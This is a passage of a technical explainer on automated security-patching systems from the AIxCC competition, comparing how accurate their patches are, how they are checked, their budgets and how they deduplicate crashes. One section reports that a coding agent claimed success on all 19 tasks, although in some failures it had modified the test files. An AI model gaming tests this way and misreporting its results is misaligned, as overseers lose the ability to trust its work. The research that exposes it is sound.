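Vincent was developed after models failed to properly fix a test vulnerability in Nginx, where the program released the same memory twice while handling an invalid request. The models kept clearing the pointer to the released memory, which addressed only the symptom in the sanitizer's report. A proper fix also had to reject the request the way Nginx rejects other invalid requests. Vincent therefore has the model write down such conventions before writing the patch.

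The subsystem, which the team now calls PatchIsland, has one coordinator and four workers. When a PoV arrives, the coordinator checks whether an existing patch already stops it. If not, it passes the PoV on for repair. A worker runs its agents one at a time, moving to the next if one fails, and several workers can run in parallel. The subsystem uses the first valid patch they produce.

Team Atlanta decided against having a model compare several patches and choose the best, because the system would have had to wait for every worker, including any that had crashed, while the patch lost value. Instead, the workers raced to produce a patch, which favoured quick, crude repairs such as deleting a function or returning from it early. Each worker therefore started with the agents that had most often produced correct patches during development.

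The order also accounted for model providers' limits on how much a customer can use a model per minute. For example, agents that used Claude models shared one worker, and two agents that used OpenAI models shared another. If one provider refused further requests, the other workers could continue.

Before submitting a patch, the coordinator built the project and ran the PoV again. It also checked that the patch changed only source files and did not modify the harness. The agents already had instructions to follow these rules, but Team Atlanta didn't rely on eight separately developed agents to do so.

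Running eight agents may solve more problems and make the system break down less often. The evidence for the first benefit is modest. In the PatchIsland paper, Kim and colleagues gave five of the agents five attempts each at 92 vulnerabilities from the competition's published challenges. MultiRetrieval and Prism each produced plausible patches for 84, as did the full PatchIsland system, while the five agents together produced them for 87. PatchIsland's first-choice agent solved 91% of the successful cases, so the others were often unnecessary.

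The benefit appears much larger in the final, with plausible patches for 42 vulnerabilities against 29 for the best agent, MultiRetrieval. That gap may overstate the benefit, because MultiRetrieval attempted only 36 of the 42 and the logs don't record which agent wrote five of the patches. The low scores of agents late in the order are also hard to interpret, because those agents mostly received problems that others had failed to solve.

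The case that using several agents makes patching more reliable is stronger. Martian failed on some projects because a code-navigation tool wouldn't start, and MultiRetrieval sometimes reached its usage limit, but other agents still produced patches. The coordinator had no backup. When it prepared systemd's files, it tried to read a link to a missing file and stopped, so Atlantis couldn't patch three vulnerabilities for which it had PoVs.

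The 92 vulnerabilities were also used for a comparison with two rivals. The results table lists 57 plausible patches for Buttercup and 16 for RoboDuck, although the accompanying text swaps the two numbers. The experiment ran each patcher outside the system it was built for. DARPA had accepted 20 patches from RoboDuck in the final, so its result of 16 probably reflects this set-up more than its ability to repair code.

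### A model trained to fetch code

An agent can't write a good patch if it hasn't seen the right code. Team Atlanta tested this on another Nginx vulnerability from the semifinal. Aider wrote 20 patches with access to the definitions of two data types and 20 without it. The patched program compiled in 18 cases with the definitions and only five without.

The team therefore trained a small open-source model, based on Meta's Llama, to choose which code to fetch. The model reads a summary of the crash and lists functions or data types to look up. Ordinary software finds them and adds them to the input, and the model can then request more. After a fixed number of rounds, a general-purpose model uses the collected code to write the patch.

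Team Atlanta used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was a weighted sum of two parts:

reward = w₁ × format + w₂ × soundness

The format part of the reward checked in every round whether the model's list was usable. The soundness part, given at the end, depended on whether the patch compiled, kept the program working and removed the vulnerability. The small model was therefore rewarded for fetching code that helped another model write a successful patch.

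The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same vulnerability:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If one attempt out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58, so training makes the successful choice of code more likely. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The team trained on one vulnerability until progress levelled off and then moved to the next, although performance sometimes dropped on a new case.

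In one example from the team's benchmark, a program used a number from a web request as a position in a table, and its range check allowed numbers that were too high. The model first requested the faulty function, then a data type whose definition contained the real number of valid positions. The patch used this number as the limit, and Kim and colleagues report that patches written without it consistently failed. Their breakdown of the final by agent leaves out Eraser, the agent built for this model, so it doesn't show whether the training helped in the final.

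### Stronger checks

A patch that passes a test with only one PoV may still fail against DARPA's pooled PoVs. Every system except Lacrosse could test a patch with several PoVs before submitting it.

| System | PoVs tested while writing | PoVs tested before submission | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 1 | All | Model as judge |
| Buttercup | Up to 15 per sanitizer | Up to 15 per sanitizer | – |
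| RoboDuck | All | All | – |
| FuzzingBrain | 1 | Up to 5 | For patches without a PoV: 25 seconds of fuzzing, model as judge |
| Artiphishell | Up to 20 per vulnerability | Up to 20 per vulnerability | 5 minutes of fuzzing, model as judge |
| BugBuster | All | All | – |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | – |

Atlantis and FuzzingBrain tested against one PoV while writing a patch to keep the loop fast, and left the wider test until the end. The wider test can still miss a bad patch if no PoV in the collection exposes the flaw. For example, the enlarged buffer passes all the tests if every name in the collection has fewer than 129 letters.

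A short fuzzing run can produce the missing input. Artiphishell fuzzed the patched program for five minutes, which allows about 3 million runs at 10,000 a second. A fuzzer that starts from a crashing ticket and uses a mutator that corrects the checksum would probably soon try a name longer than 128 letters. But fuzzing detects only failures. A patch that made the library reject every ticket would do well in this test, because the program would never reach the copying step.

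A model can look for that kind of mistake by reading the patch. In Atlantis, a model checked whether a patch fixed the root cause and followed the planned strategy. Artiphishell and FuzzingBrain used a model to check whether a patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. This review can catch mistakes that tests miss, but the reviewing model may make the same error about the program as the model that wrote the patch.

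Zhang and colleagues note that the systems with more accurate patches generally checked them using several proofs of vulnerability (PoVs), fuzzing of the patched code, or review by a language model, but the researchers didn't test these checks separately.

### Choosing the smallest set of patches

A fuzzer can find dozens of PoVs for one vulnerability, and a system that submitted a patch for each would send many duplicates. Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster avoided this by looking for the smallest set of patches that stopped every known PoV.

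Suppose the ticket library has a second flaw and crashes if a ticket lists 20 or more journeys. A system has two PoVs for this flaw and three for the long names. It has written three patches:

| Patch | 20 journeys | 30 journeys | 70-letter name | 100-letter name | 200-letter name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: limit the number of journeys | Stops | Stops | – | – | – |
| B: enlarge the name buffer to 128 bytes | – | – | Stops | Stops | – |
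| C: reject names over 64 letters | – | – | Stops | Stops | Stops |

No single patch stops all five PoVs, but patches A and C together do, so the system can drop B. It can determine this just by running every PoV against every patched program, without analyzing either flaw.

The result depends on when the system submits. If the 200-letter name turns up last, B looks like a good patch until then. Atlantis and Buttercup calculated the set whenever a new PoV arrived and submitted immediately, so they would already have sent B. BugBuster calculated the set once an hour, so it would send only A and C if everything arrived within the same hour. Artiphishell waited at least 60 minutes before submitting and started with the patches that stopped the most PoVs.

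Under the competition's rules, waiting could lose more points than submitting an inaccurate patch. Leaving bundles aside, immediate PoVs and correct patches for both flaws are worth 16 points. Sending B as well makes four of five submissions accurate and lowers the score by about 0.03 points. Delaying A and C by an hour in a 12-hour scan loses 0.25 points each, or about 20 times as much in total. A maintainer who has to read the patches might still prefer to wait the hour.

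When recalculating, Atlantis and BugBuster considered only PoVs that no earlier patch had stopped, which was simpler. Buttercup and Artiphishell recalculated the whole set, which could give a better answer but might also replace a patch they had already submitted, creating a duplicate.

Favouring patches that stop more PoVs can be risky. Kim and colleagues warn in the PatchIsland paper of the "superman patch," a complicated change that fixes several unrelated problems at once. A patch containing both A and C would stop all five PoVs, but a maintainer would find two separate patches easier to review.

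### Patches without a PoV

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also wrote patches for suspected flaws that they hadn't been able to trigger. Some flaws, like the one behind AES encryption in curl, are easy to see in the code but hard to reach with an input. A correct patch for such a flaw earned points even without a PoV.

Without a PoV, the system cannot perform step 4 of the loop. It can still check that a patch compiles and passes the project's tests, but a harmless change to code that was already correct would pass too. All three teams therefore limited the number of such patches per project and submitted them late, which gave the rest of the system time to find a PoV and test the repair properly. The table shows how many points a correct patch was still worth at the earliest time each system would submit it, compared with 6 at the start.

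| System | Earliest submission | Points in a full scan | Points in a delta scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | After 45 minutes | 5.81 | 5.63 |
| FuzzingBrain | Halfway through | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 3.13 | 3.25 |

RoboDuck took the greatest risk on timing, but it took into account how well its patches for proven flaws had done before sending one for an unproven flaw. FuzzingBrain used a model to rank the suspected flaws and tested the patches with the short fuzzing run and the judge. Lacrosse waited nearly until the end, giving up almost half the possible points to do so.

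These three teams had the lowest patch accuracy in the final, but this doesn't show that unproven patches were the cause. They were also the only teams that didn't calculate a smallest set of patches, and Zhang and colleagues link the low accuracy of RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain mainly to bursts of invalid patches on one or two projects.

A system could also accidentally fix a flaw for which it had no PoV. The organizers had planted the same mistake in five places in shadowsocks-libev, and three systems repaired places for which they had no PoV. Two of those three wrote patches only in response to a PoV. Atlantis had a PoV for a faulty length check on one keyword, and its patch corrected the same check for two other keywords.

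## How often the patches were right

Usually only someone who knows the software will notice that a plausible patch is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had experts review the work of two patching agents on all 63 injected vulnerabilities. Each agent correctly repaired about half of them.

### Two agents in the laboratory

The two agents were MultiRetrieval, which Atlantis also used in the final, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024 and so could not have included the final's challenges. The researchers gave each agent the organizers' PoV, the sanitizer's report and the stack trace. Unlike the finalists' patchers, neither agent had to find the flaw first or compete with other tasks for machines.

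Each agent had three runs per vulnerability, with up to three patches per run. Software built each patched program, reran the PoV and ran the project's tests. Two experts then examined the patches that passed. Zhang and colleagues counted an agent as having fixed a vulnerability if any of its three runs produced a correct patch.

| Result, out of 63 vulnerabilities | MultiRetrieval | Claude Code |
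|---|---|---|
| Passed every automatic check | 57 | 53 |
| Passed, but semantically wrong | 26 (45.6% of 57) | 20 (37.7% of 53) |
| Correctly patched | 31 | 33 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the 57 and 53 as patches, but they apparently counted one result per vulnerability, because subtracting the wrong patches from each total leaves exactly the number of vulnerabilities repaired.

On the automatic checks alone, MultiRetrieval would have scored 90% and Claude Code 84%. The review cut these figures to 49% and 52%, which put Claude Code ahead. Daniel Vaughan's *PatchBench* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark published that September, reports that judging patches only by whether they stop the crash inflates the success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. MultiRetrieval's factor was 1.84 (57 ÷ 31), even though its patches also had to pass the projects' tests.

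Model fees were about $222 for MultiRetrieval and $120 for Claude Code. Reviewing each agent's patches took a person-week, which almost certainly cost far more.

The two agents repaired 36 vulnerabilities in total. Most were well-known types of flaw where the sanitizer's report indicated the cause and the surrounding code was enough to work out the fix. Typical repairs added a missing length check or deleted a planted backdoor.

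### Kinds of mistake

Some of the wrong patches suppressed the symptom without fixing the fault. Several flaws in PDFBox, for example, could cause an endless loop, and patches commonly added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions. The limit ends the loop, but a valid document that needs more repetitions might no longer load.

Other patches were incomplete. Another PDFBox flaw let an XML document make the program load outside data. XML parsers have several settings that control this, and some patches left out a critical one.

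A patch can also remove the vulnerability but change what the program does for ordinary users. Commons Compress extracts archives that may contain relative symbolic links, which give another file's location relative to their own. The program only needed to check whether a link led outside the intended folder, but one patch rewrote relative links as absolute paths, so they would stop working if a user moved the extracted files. The project's tests did not cover this case.

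Some patches introduced new bugs. One patch to shadowsocks-libev added an extra "break", an instruction that leaves a block of code early, so part of the program's encoding logic could never run.

Other mistakes came from missing domain knowledge. A network packet includes its own length, which an attacker can set to anything, and Wireshark also has a length that it has verified. For one of the Wireshark vulnerabilities, some patches used the wrong one. Someone who had worked on Wireshark would probably notice this at once, but the code compiles and runs with either length.

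Better automatic checks could catch some of these errors. For example, a test that extracts an archive with a relative link would reveal the rewritten paths. The repetition limit seems harder to catch, because the patched program no longer hangs and most documents still load.

### The finalists' own patches

The final's records give each system's patch accuracy. The number of accurate patches below is calculated from the percentages.

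| System | Patches counted | Accurate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

These percentages are not comparable, mainly because each system chose what to submit. Artiphishell submitted only 11 patches, all of them accurate, and Zhang and colleagues think its strict filtering and the particular projects it patched explain much of that result. RoboDuck's accuracy was less than a third of Artiphishell's, yet it delivered nearly twice as many accurate patches, and one more than Buttercup.

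Comparing the finalists with the two laboratory agents is even harder, because the laboratory error rates cover only results that had passed every automatic check. In the final, a patch also counted as inaccurate if it did not compile or fixed no known vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain generated patches in parallel without adequately removing duplicates. So the 68% of RoboDuck's patches that failed did not necessarily contain subtle errors that only an expert would catch.

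Zhang and colleagues compare the error rates of Atlantis (16%) and Buttercup (21%) with those of the laboratory agents (38–46%). Testing patches against several PoVs probably explains part of the difference. But the laboratory agents had to attempt all 63 vulnerabilities, while the finalists mostly attempted those for which they had a PoV, and these may have been easier to repair.

### Where the finalists and the laboratory agents differed

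Counting vulnerabilities avoids comparing rates with different denominators. Together, the finalists repaired 16 vulnerabilities that both laboratory agents failed to repair, and missed 9 that at least one laboratory agent repaired. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

| | At least one laboratory agent succeeded | Both failed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finalist succeeded | 27 | 16 |
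| No finalist succeeded | 9 | 11 |

The top row adds up to 43, which matches DARPA's count of patched vulnerabilities.

In some of the 16 cases, the sanitizer's report was misleading. The networking library Mongoose has a combined file of its source code, but the reports listed only the separate files, so the laboratory agents edited those and missed the combined one. In systemd and libexif, a pointer still referred to memory that the program had already released. The laboratory agents fixed the code that called the faulty memory function, whereas a finalist fixed the function itself, which also protects any other code that calls it.

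It isn't clear which feature of the finalists' systems explains their better results. Seven systems with a choice of several models had more chances to succeed than two agents using one model, and some finalists also had newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.

Most finalists had patching agents comparable to the two tested in the laboratory, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the nine misses mainly to problems elsewhere in the systems. A system may not have found a PoV, may have had too many to process at once, or may have broken down.

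Of the 11 vulnerabilities that nobody repaired, Zhang and colleagues discuss seven, all in Java:

- four endless loops, three in PDFBox and one in POI
- an integer overflow in PDFBox
- a search pattern in POI that takes extremely long on certain text
- a disguised backdoor in POI that crashes the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs.

A patcher can learn little about where a fault is from an endless loop or a crash of the virtual machine. For the search pattern, an agent has to work out which text would be slowest to process, and Zhang and colleagues suggest using conventional pattern-analysis tools for this.

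*Prism* (2026), a paper on one of Atlantis's agents, reports that the agent repaired 77 of 92 AIxCC vulnerabilities. The agent succeeded more often when the code that needed changing appeared in the stack trace. It repaired 64 of those 71 vulnerabilities (90%), compared with 13 of the other 21 (62%). The other tools in the comparison repaired considerably fewer of the same 21.

### General coding agents against specialized patchers

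Researchers have since tested newer models on patching and found success rates from 26% to 84%. The highest figure comes from *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, published in March 2026 by a group at Texas A&M that includes members of the FuzzingBrain team.

The group rebuilt three kinds of patcher: a workflow with fixed steps, a single agent that chooses its own steps, and a team of agents with separate roles. It compared them with Claude Code on 19 Java vulnerabilities from AIxCC delta scans. Every patcher received the PoV and the code change that introduced the flaw. A patch counted as successful if it stopped the PoV and passed the project's tests. No expert reviewed the patches.

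| Architecture | Repaired with GPT-5 | Repaired with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | 12 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Single agent | 12 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Several agents | 13 of 19 | 8 of 19 |
| Claude Code | – | 16 of 19 |

Claude Code reported success on all 19. The researchers ran the full tests themselves and found three cases where the patched program failed or the agent had modified the test files. One failure was an endless loop in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers. Claude Code stopped after its first change without trying every PoV, while the team of agents using GPT-5 fixed the flaw. A system that used Claude Code as its patcher would still need independent checks like those the finalists built.

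Claude Code searched the code by writing and running its own scripts, whereas the specialized agents had a fixed set of tools. This flexibility took more tokens, about 103,000 to 367,000 per successful repair, compared with about 3,600 to 72,000 for the single agent using GPT-5.

The researchers conclude that architecture and the number of iterations matter more than the model alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of repairs ranged from eight to 16, depending on the architecture. But switching the team of agents from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5 added five repairs, more than most changes of architecture did. With only 19 tasks, a difference of two or three repairs could easily be due to chance.

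### The same 63 flaws, with newer models

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Copilot and Gemini CLI) and five models on the 63 vulnerabilities from the final. The agents and models were the versions available that February. Each combination had one run per vulnerability, with up to three attempts, and received the error message after a failed attempt. Team members then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

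The best combinations of model and agent correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, or 71%, and about 80% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were correct. The weakest combination repaired about 36, and about 60% of its passing patches were correct. Changing the model usually mattered more than changing the agent. The clearest gain came from replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6.

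Automatic checks alone would have hidden most of the progress since 2025. Correct repairs rose from 33 to 45. But if about 80% of the best combinations' passing patches were right, 45 correct repairs imply about 56 passing patches, only three more than Claude Code produced with the 2025 model. The true improvement in correct repairs may be larger, because the 2025 figure combines three runs and the 2026 figure comes from one.

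The team also sorted the 145 wrong patches by type, placing some in more than one group:

| Mistake | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong security strategy | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Many of the 2026 agents still trusted the length given in a Wireshark packet. Some enlarged a buffer, much like the 128-byte patch for the ticket library, instead of correcting a size that was off by one. Other patches used the wrong security strategy, including several for Log4j, a Java logging library in which a log message could trigger a lookup on an outside server. Many agents restricted the lookup to certain protocols, but the correct repair disables it entirely.

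All 145 wrong patches were for 34 of the vulnerabilities, and different agents often wrote different patches for the same vulnerability. The team therefore tested whether a model could choose the best of several candidate patches that had all passed the automatic checks. On vulnerabilities with at least one wrong patch, the model's choices were right more often than any single agent's patches for almost every number of candidates, and as often as the best agent's for the rest. Three candidates worked best on average, and adding more did not reliably help.

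Team Atlanta had ruled out this kind of selection for the final because it was too slow, but a maintainer with more time could use it. It can't help when every candidate patch is wrong, and the team tried it only on the 63 vulnerabilities from the final.

### A vendor's test on harder flaws

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password-manager company 1Password, reports the lowest success rate. It found that 26.0% of the patches from two leading models closed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20.1% closed it but wrongly changed the program's behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

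The company's researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. Maintainers had disclosed them between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training. In tests on older flaws, models can repeat fixes they saw in training. According to Daniel Vaughan, about one in four of the agents' repairs in PatchBench was a memorized patch.

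The six flaws were also chosen to be difficult. According to *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, the maintainers' own fixes had to change several files, functions or paths through the code. The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three set-ups, from a single attempt to free exploration, with nine prompts per vulnerability. Some prompts gave wrong information about the cause or the repair. The researchers ran each combination 20 times, which produced 6,480 patches, and excluded 400 from the analysis because the model appeared to have looked for the published fix.

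More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. For example, attackers could get their input evaluated as code in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications. Many patches altered certain characters in the input to block this, but other input might still get past them. A proper repair replaces the evaluator with a restricted one.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. Each of the two models that wrote the patches graded its own work and the other's, and the published figures average the two grades. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a blog post openly hostile to the company, cites figures from the full paper. The automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time, and the graders caught only 24 of the 248 patches for the Linux flaw that reintroduced a known kernel bug. The 26.0% is therefore a rough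 estimate, and the study probably undercounts new vulnerabilities.

### Why the success rates differ

Much of the gap between the Texas A&M result and the others comes from how success was defined. Claude Code's 16 out of 19 is 84%. With the 2025 model, it also scored 84% on the 63 vulnerabilities before the experts reviewed its patches, but only 52% afterward. Nobody reviewed the 16 patches this way, so some may also be semantically wrong.

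Both Team Atlanta and 1Password rejected patches that changed normal behaviour, so their definitions are closer. The difference between 71% and 26% probably comes more from the choice of vulnerabilities. Many of the AIxCC vulnerabilities needed only a small change near the crash, and Team Atlanta says the organizers aimed for variety rather than difficulty. Mierczuk and colleagues excluded simple repairs from the start.

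The success rates also depend on how the studies count attempts. Team Atlanta's agents could try again after a failed check, and 71% is the result of the best combinations. 1Password's 26.0% is an average over all set-ups and prompts, including those that allowed only one attempt. If a model repaired a flaw in 26% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of three attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.74³, or about 59%. The actual gain would be smaller, because a model that misunderstands a flaw once will often do so again. Someone would also have to recognize a correct patch among the three.

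It is less clear how much the misleading prompts lowered the result. 1Password gives a success rate of 31% with correct information and 15% with incorrect information. On those figures, bad prompts would explain only a small part of the gap. flyingpenguin also gives 15% for incorrect guidance but 65% for correct guidance, which would make the prompts a major cause. The two sets of figures may measure different things. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have limited what the patching tools could do.

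None of these studies had human developers repair the same flaws under the same conditions, so the error rates have no human baseline. Experienced maintainers also make mistakes. According to flyingpenguin, the Linux developers' first fix for the kernel flaw contained an off-by-one error, which they corrected in the next change.

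## Coordinating the parts: scheduling, duplicates, outside reports and linked evidence

A finalist could have up to eight challenge projects running at once, each with its own deadline. Besides finding and repairing flaws, its system had to divide processor cores, money and model access among the projects. It also had to recognize crashes with the same cause, judge the organizers' SARIF reports and link its results into bundles.

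### Dividing money, model access and cores

Atlantis started a separate manager for each challenge project, so that a failure on one project would not stop the others. The manager divided the unspent budget by the number of remaining projects. If the first 26 of 53 projects each spent $500 of the $50,000 model budget, the other 27 could spend about $1,370 each, compared with $943 at the start. This rule kept early projects from using up the money for later ones, but it could leave money unspent at the end.

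Kim and colleagues give the planned division of the model budget:

| Part of Atlantis | Planned budget | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantis-Multilang | $18,563 | 37.1% |
| Atlantis-C | $9,281 | 18.6% |
| Atlantis-Java | $9,281 | 18.6% |
| Patching | $12,375 | 24.8% |
| SARIF reports | $500 | 1.0% |

Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java never worked on the same project, so Multilang and the language-specific module had equal amounts of money on each project. The plan also allotted $21,933 to Anthropic's models and $20,052 to OpenAI's. According to Zhang and colleagues, Atlantis spent about $20,000 with Anthropic but only $6,600 with OpenAI.

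Atlantis enforced the limits by sending every model request through LiteLLM, an open-source program that forwards requests to different providers and records what they cost. Each module had its own access key with a spending limit. Chin, Kim and colleagues, in *OSS-CRS* (2026), examined the published code of all seven finalists and found that five used LiteLLM. Every team still wrote its own software for tracking costs and choosing models.

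The providers' per-minute limits also restricted model use. Anthropic's standard limits were too low for this many simultaneous tasks, so the organizers negotiated limits more than four times as high. Atlantis could then process 1.775 million tokens a minute with Claude Sonnet 4. Team Atlanta capped Multilang at 1.125 million, patching at 300,000, and the C and Java modules at 375,000 each. The caps stopped any one module from using the whole allowance, but they could not guarantee every module its full share because they added up to 2.175 million. Team Atlanta had run into exhausted quotas and unexplained outages during the rehearsals.

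Atlantis gave each project three 64-core machines for coordination, SARIF analysis and shared tools, and five 32-core machines for patching. It divided the remaining cores equally between its two bug-finding modules, Multilang and the language-specific module. If the 1,500 cores planned for a full scan included the 352 in the fixed machines, each bug-finding module had about 570.

The Multilang module gave each harness its own share of the machines for the whole task, while the Atlantis-C module rotated the harnesses, normally every 20 minutes, and used at most 15 machines per project. If each of Wireshark's 47 harnesses had one fuzzing task, a full rotation on 15 machines would take 80 minutes, and each harness would get just under two hours of fuzzing in a six-hour delta scan.

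Rotation let Atlantis-C drop a harness partway through a task when the slower reachability analysis ruled that harness out, but the restarts took time. Some harnesses started so slowly that they looked broken under a short time limit, so the team let a fuzzer use its whole 20-minute turn to start.

### A platform of 53 components and a set of scripts

Artiphishell and FuzzingBrain coordinated their parts in opposite ways. Artiphishell's platform started its 53 components on demand and passed results between them. FuzzingBrain's strategies were standalone scripts, so adding a new one took little more than writing another script.

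Chin and colleagues counted the container images in each system. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Artiphishell had 53, BugBuster 16, FuzzingBrain four and RoboDuck one. Artiphishell also needed a message queue and two kinds of database to connect its parts, while FuzzingBrain needed none.

A platform like Artiphishell's can start a root-cause finder as soon as a fuzzer reports a crash, then send the result to two different patchers. But each added component is another that can fail. If each had a 99% chance of working throughout a task, all 53 would work only 59% of the time (0.99⁵³), while four would all work 96% of the time. This comparison exaggerates the risk, because a good platform can keep working when a component fails.

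FuzzingBrain's finish one place above Artiphishell is weak evidence that simpler systems do better. Shellphish reported several system problems after the final, including a wrongly configured model budget, and Artiphishell spent only $2,900 of its $50,000 on models. Atlantis won, although it was also large and complex. Team Atlanta deliberately shared little between its modules, so the number of components may matter less than how many of them depend on one another.

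Trail of Bits rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch after the semifinal. The company's *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* gives three reasons: more complex analysis tools, greater reliability, and the ability to easily change the system's scale and cost between rounds.

### Recognizing duplicate crashes

A fuzzer can produce hundreds of crashing inputs from a single flaw, so a system has to group crashes by cause, a step called deduplication. If it groups crashes from different flaws together, it may never submit or repair some of those flaws. If it treats one flaw as several, it wastes money on repeated repairs.

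Suppose the ticket library from the earlier example has one function that copies the passenger's name on line 40 and a seat label on line 52, without checking the length of either. The library calls this function for both single and return tickets. Four tickets crash it:

| Ticket | Type | Crashes on line |
|---|---|---|
| 70-letter name | Single | 40 |
| 200-letter name | Single | 40 |
| 70-letter name | Return | 40 |
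| Overlong seat label | Single | 52 |

There are two flaws, but the number a system counts depends on what it compares:

| What the system compares | Flaws counted |
|---|---|
| The bytes of the input | 4 |
| The whole stack trace, with line numbers | 3 |
| The crashing function and line | 2 |
| The crashing function only | 1 |

Comparing the function and line gives the right answer here, but it would fail if one mistake caused crashes on several lines.

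Lacrosse compared hashes of the inputs to find duplicates, but this method detects only identical files. It produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability. Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster used the method from ClusterFuzz, Google's software for managing large fuzzing operations. Atlantis compared stack traces and added special rules for particular types of bug. RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain first compared stack traces or other crash details, then asked a model whether the remaining crashes had the same cause.

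Some systems merged the five overflows in shadowsocks-libev because their comparison was too coarse. Zhang and colleagues report that grouping by function, by general similarity or by libFuzzer's crash labels failed to separate the overflows.

Line numbers would have separated the overflows, but they help less with timeouts such as those in PDFBox, because a program in an endless loop stops wherever it is when time runs out. No team had a finer method for telling timeouts apart. The repeated stack records that Atlantis's patcher used to find such loops might also have helped with this.

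Under the competition's rules, merging distinct flaws usually lost a team more points than submitting duplicates. A team could lose 12 points for the PoV, patch and bundle if it missed a flaw, while a late duplicate reduced the value of a PoV by at most one point. All the teams therefore submitted each PoV that looked new as soon as they could.

Duplicates wasted more resources at the repair stage, because each could start another patching run and lead to a surplus patch. Atlantis accepted at most ten repair requests for each combination of fuzzer and sanitizer. This limited the waste, but ten unrecognized duplicates could use up the allowance before a different flaw appeared. Its logs contain 118 verified PoVs, but only 43 remain in the official results after duplicates were removed, so Atlantis's own duplicate check probably missed many of them.

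### Judging the organizers' reports

A SARIF report described a suspected flaw and its location in the code but included no PoV. Under the published rules (AIxCC, 2025), a report was correct only if the stated type of flaw existed at the stated location. A report of a buffer overflow in the ticket library's checksum routine would be incorrect, even though the library has an overflow elsewhere.

The rules also guaranteed that each correctly reported flaw had an input that could trigger it through a harness. A system could therefore confirm a report by finding a matching PoV, but failing to find one did not prove the report false, since the system might have missed the right input. Systems that relied only on PoVs had no way to reject the five false reports among the 13.

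Another option would be to reject a report if no harness could reach the code. Kim and colleagues tested Atlantis's static analysis on flaws they knew were reachable. It found a route to 28 of 31 in C, but only 45 of 57 in Java. Rejecting the rest would have discarded about a fifth of the valid Java reports.

As evidence, the finalists used a matching PoV, a match with a suspected flaw already on the system's own list, or a model's opinion. The numbers of correct verdicts in the table are calculated from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues give.

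| System | How it judged a report | Verdicts counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Confirmed it if a PoV matched; otherwise gave no verdict | 8 | 6 |
| Buttercup | Same as Atlantis | 1 | 1 |
| FuzzingBrain | Confirmed it if a PoV matched or a model agreed; never rejected one | 7 | 7 |
| RoboDuck | Rejected it unless it matched a suspected flaw; could change the verdict later | 7 | 5 |
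| Artiphishell | Asked a model | 12 | 9 |
| BugBuster | Asked a model; looked for a matching PoV if the model was unsure | 13 | 10 |
| Lacrosse | Asked a model | 0 | – |

Zhang and colleagues give Artiphishell's result as 9 of 13, although they count only 12 verdicts. The thirteenth may be a verdict that the system replaced, because replaced verdicts counted as wrong.

BugBuster had the best result, judging 10 of the 13 reports correctly, and Artiphishell got nine right. Eight of the reports were valid, so a system that confirmed every report would have got eight right. Thirteen reports are too few to establish how well models judge such reports.

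Matching errors also led Atlantis to confirm two false reports. Its first matching method compared the lines named in a report with those a PoV had executed. This worked badly because unrelated crashes often pass through the same general-purpose code. Team Atlanta then switched to a language model that decided using the report, the relevant source code and the crash log or patch. The model was allowed to return "uncertain".

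Kim and colleagues tested this model on 292 cases, of which 58 were true matches:

| Evidence given to the model | True matches found | False matches |
|---|---|---|
| Crash log | 50 | 5 |
| Patch | 51 | 2 |
| Both | 53 | 4 |

They conclude that combining the evidence improved precision. The combination was more precise than the crash log alone, but the patch alone produced the fewest false matches.

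In the final, Atlantis earned almost the full six points for its six correct verdicts. Later verdicts were worth less, so Atlantis must have confirmed these reports soon after they arrived, presumably because it already had matching PoVs. RoboDuck could answer early even without a PoV. If it later changed a rejection to a confirmation, the first verdict counted as inaccurate, but the new one could still earn points.

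### Linking the evidence

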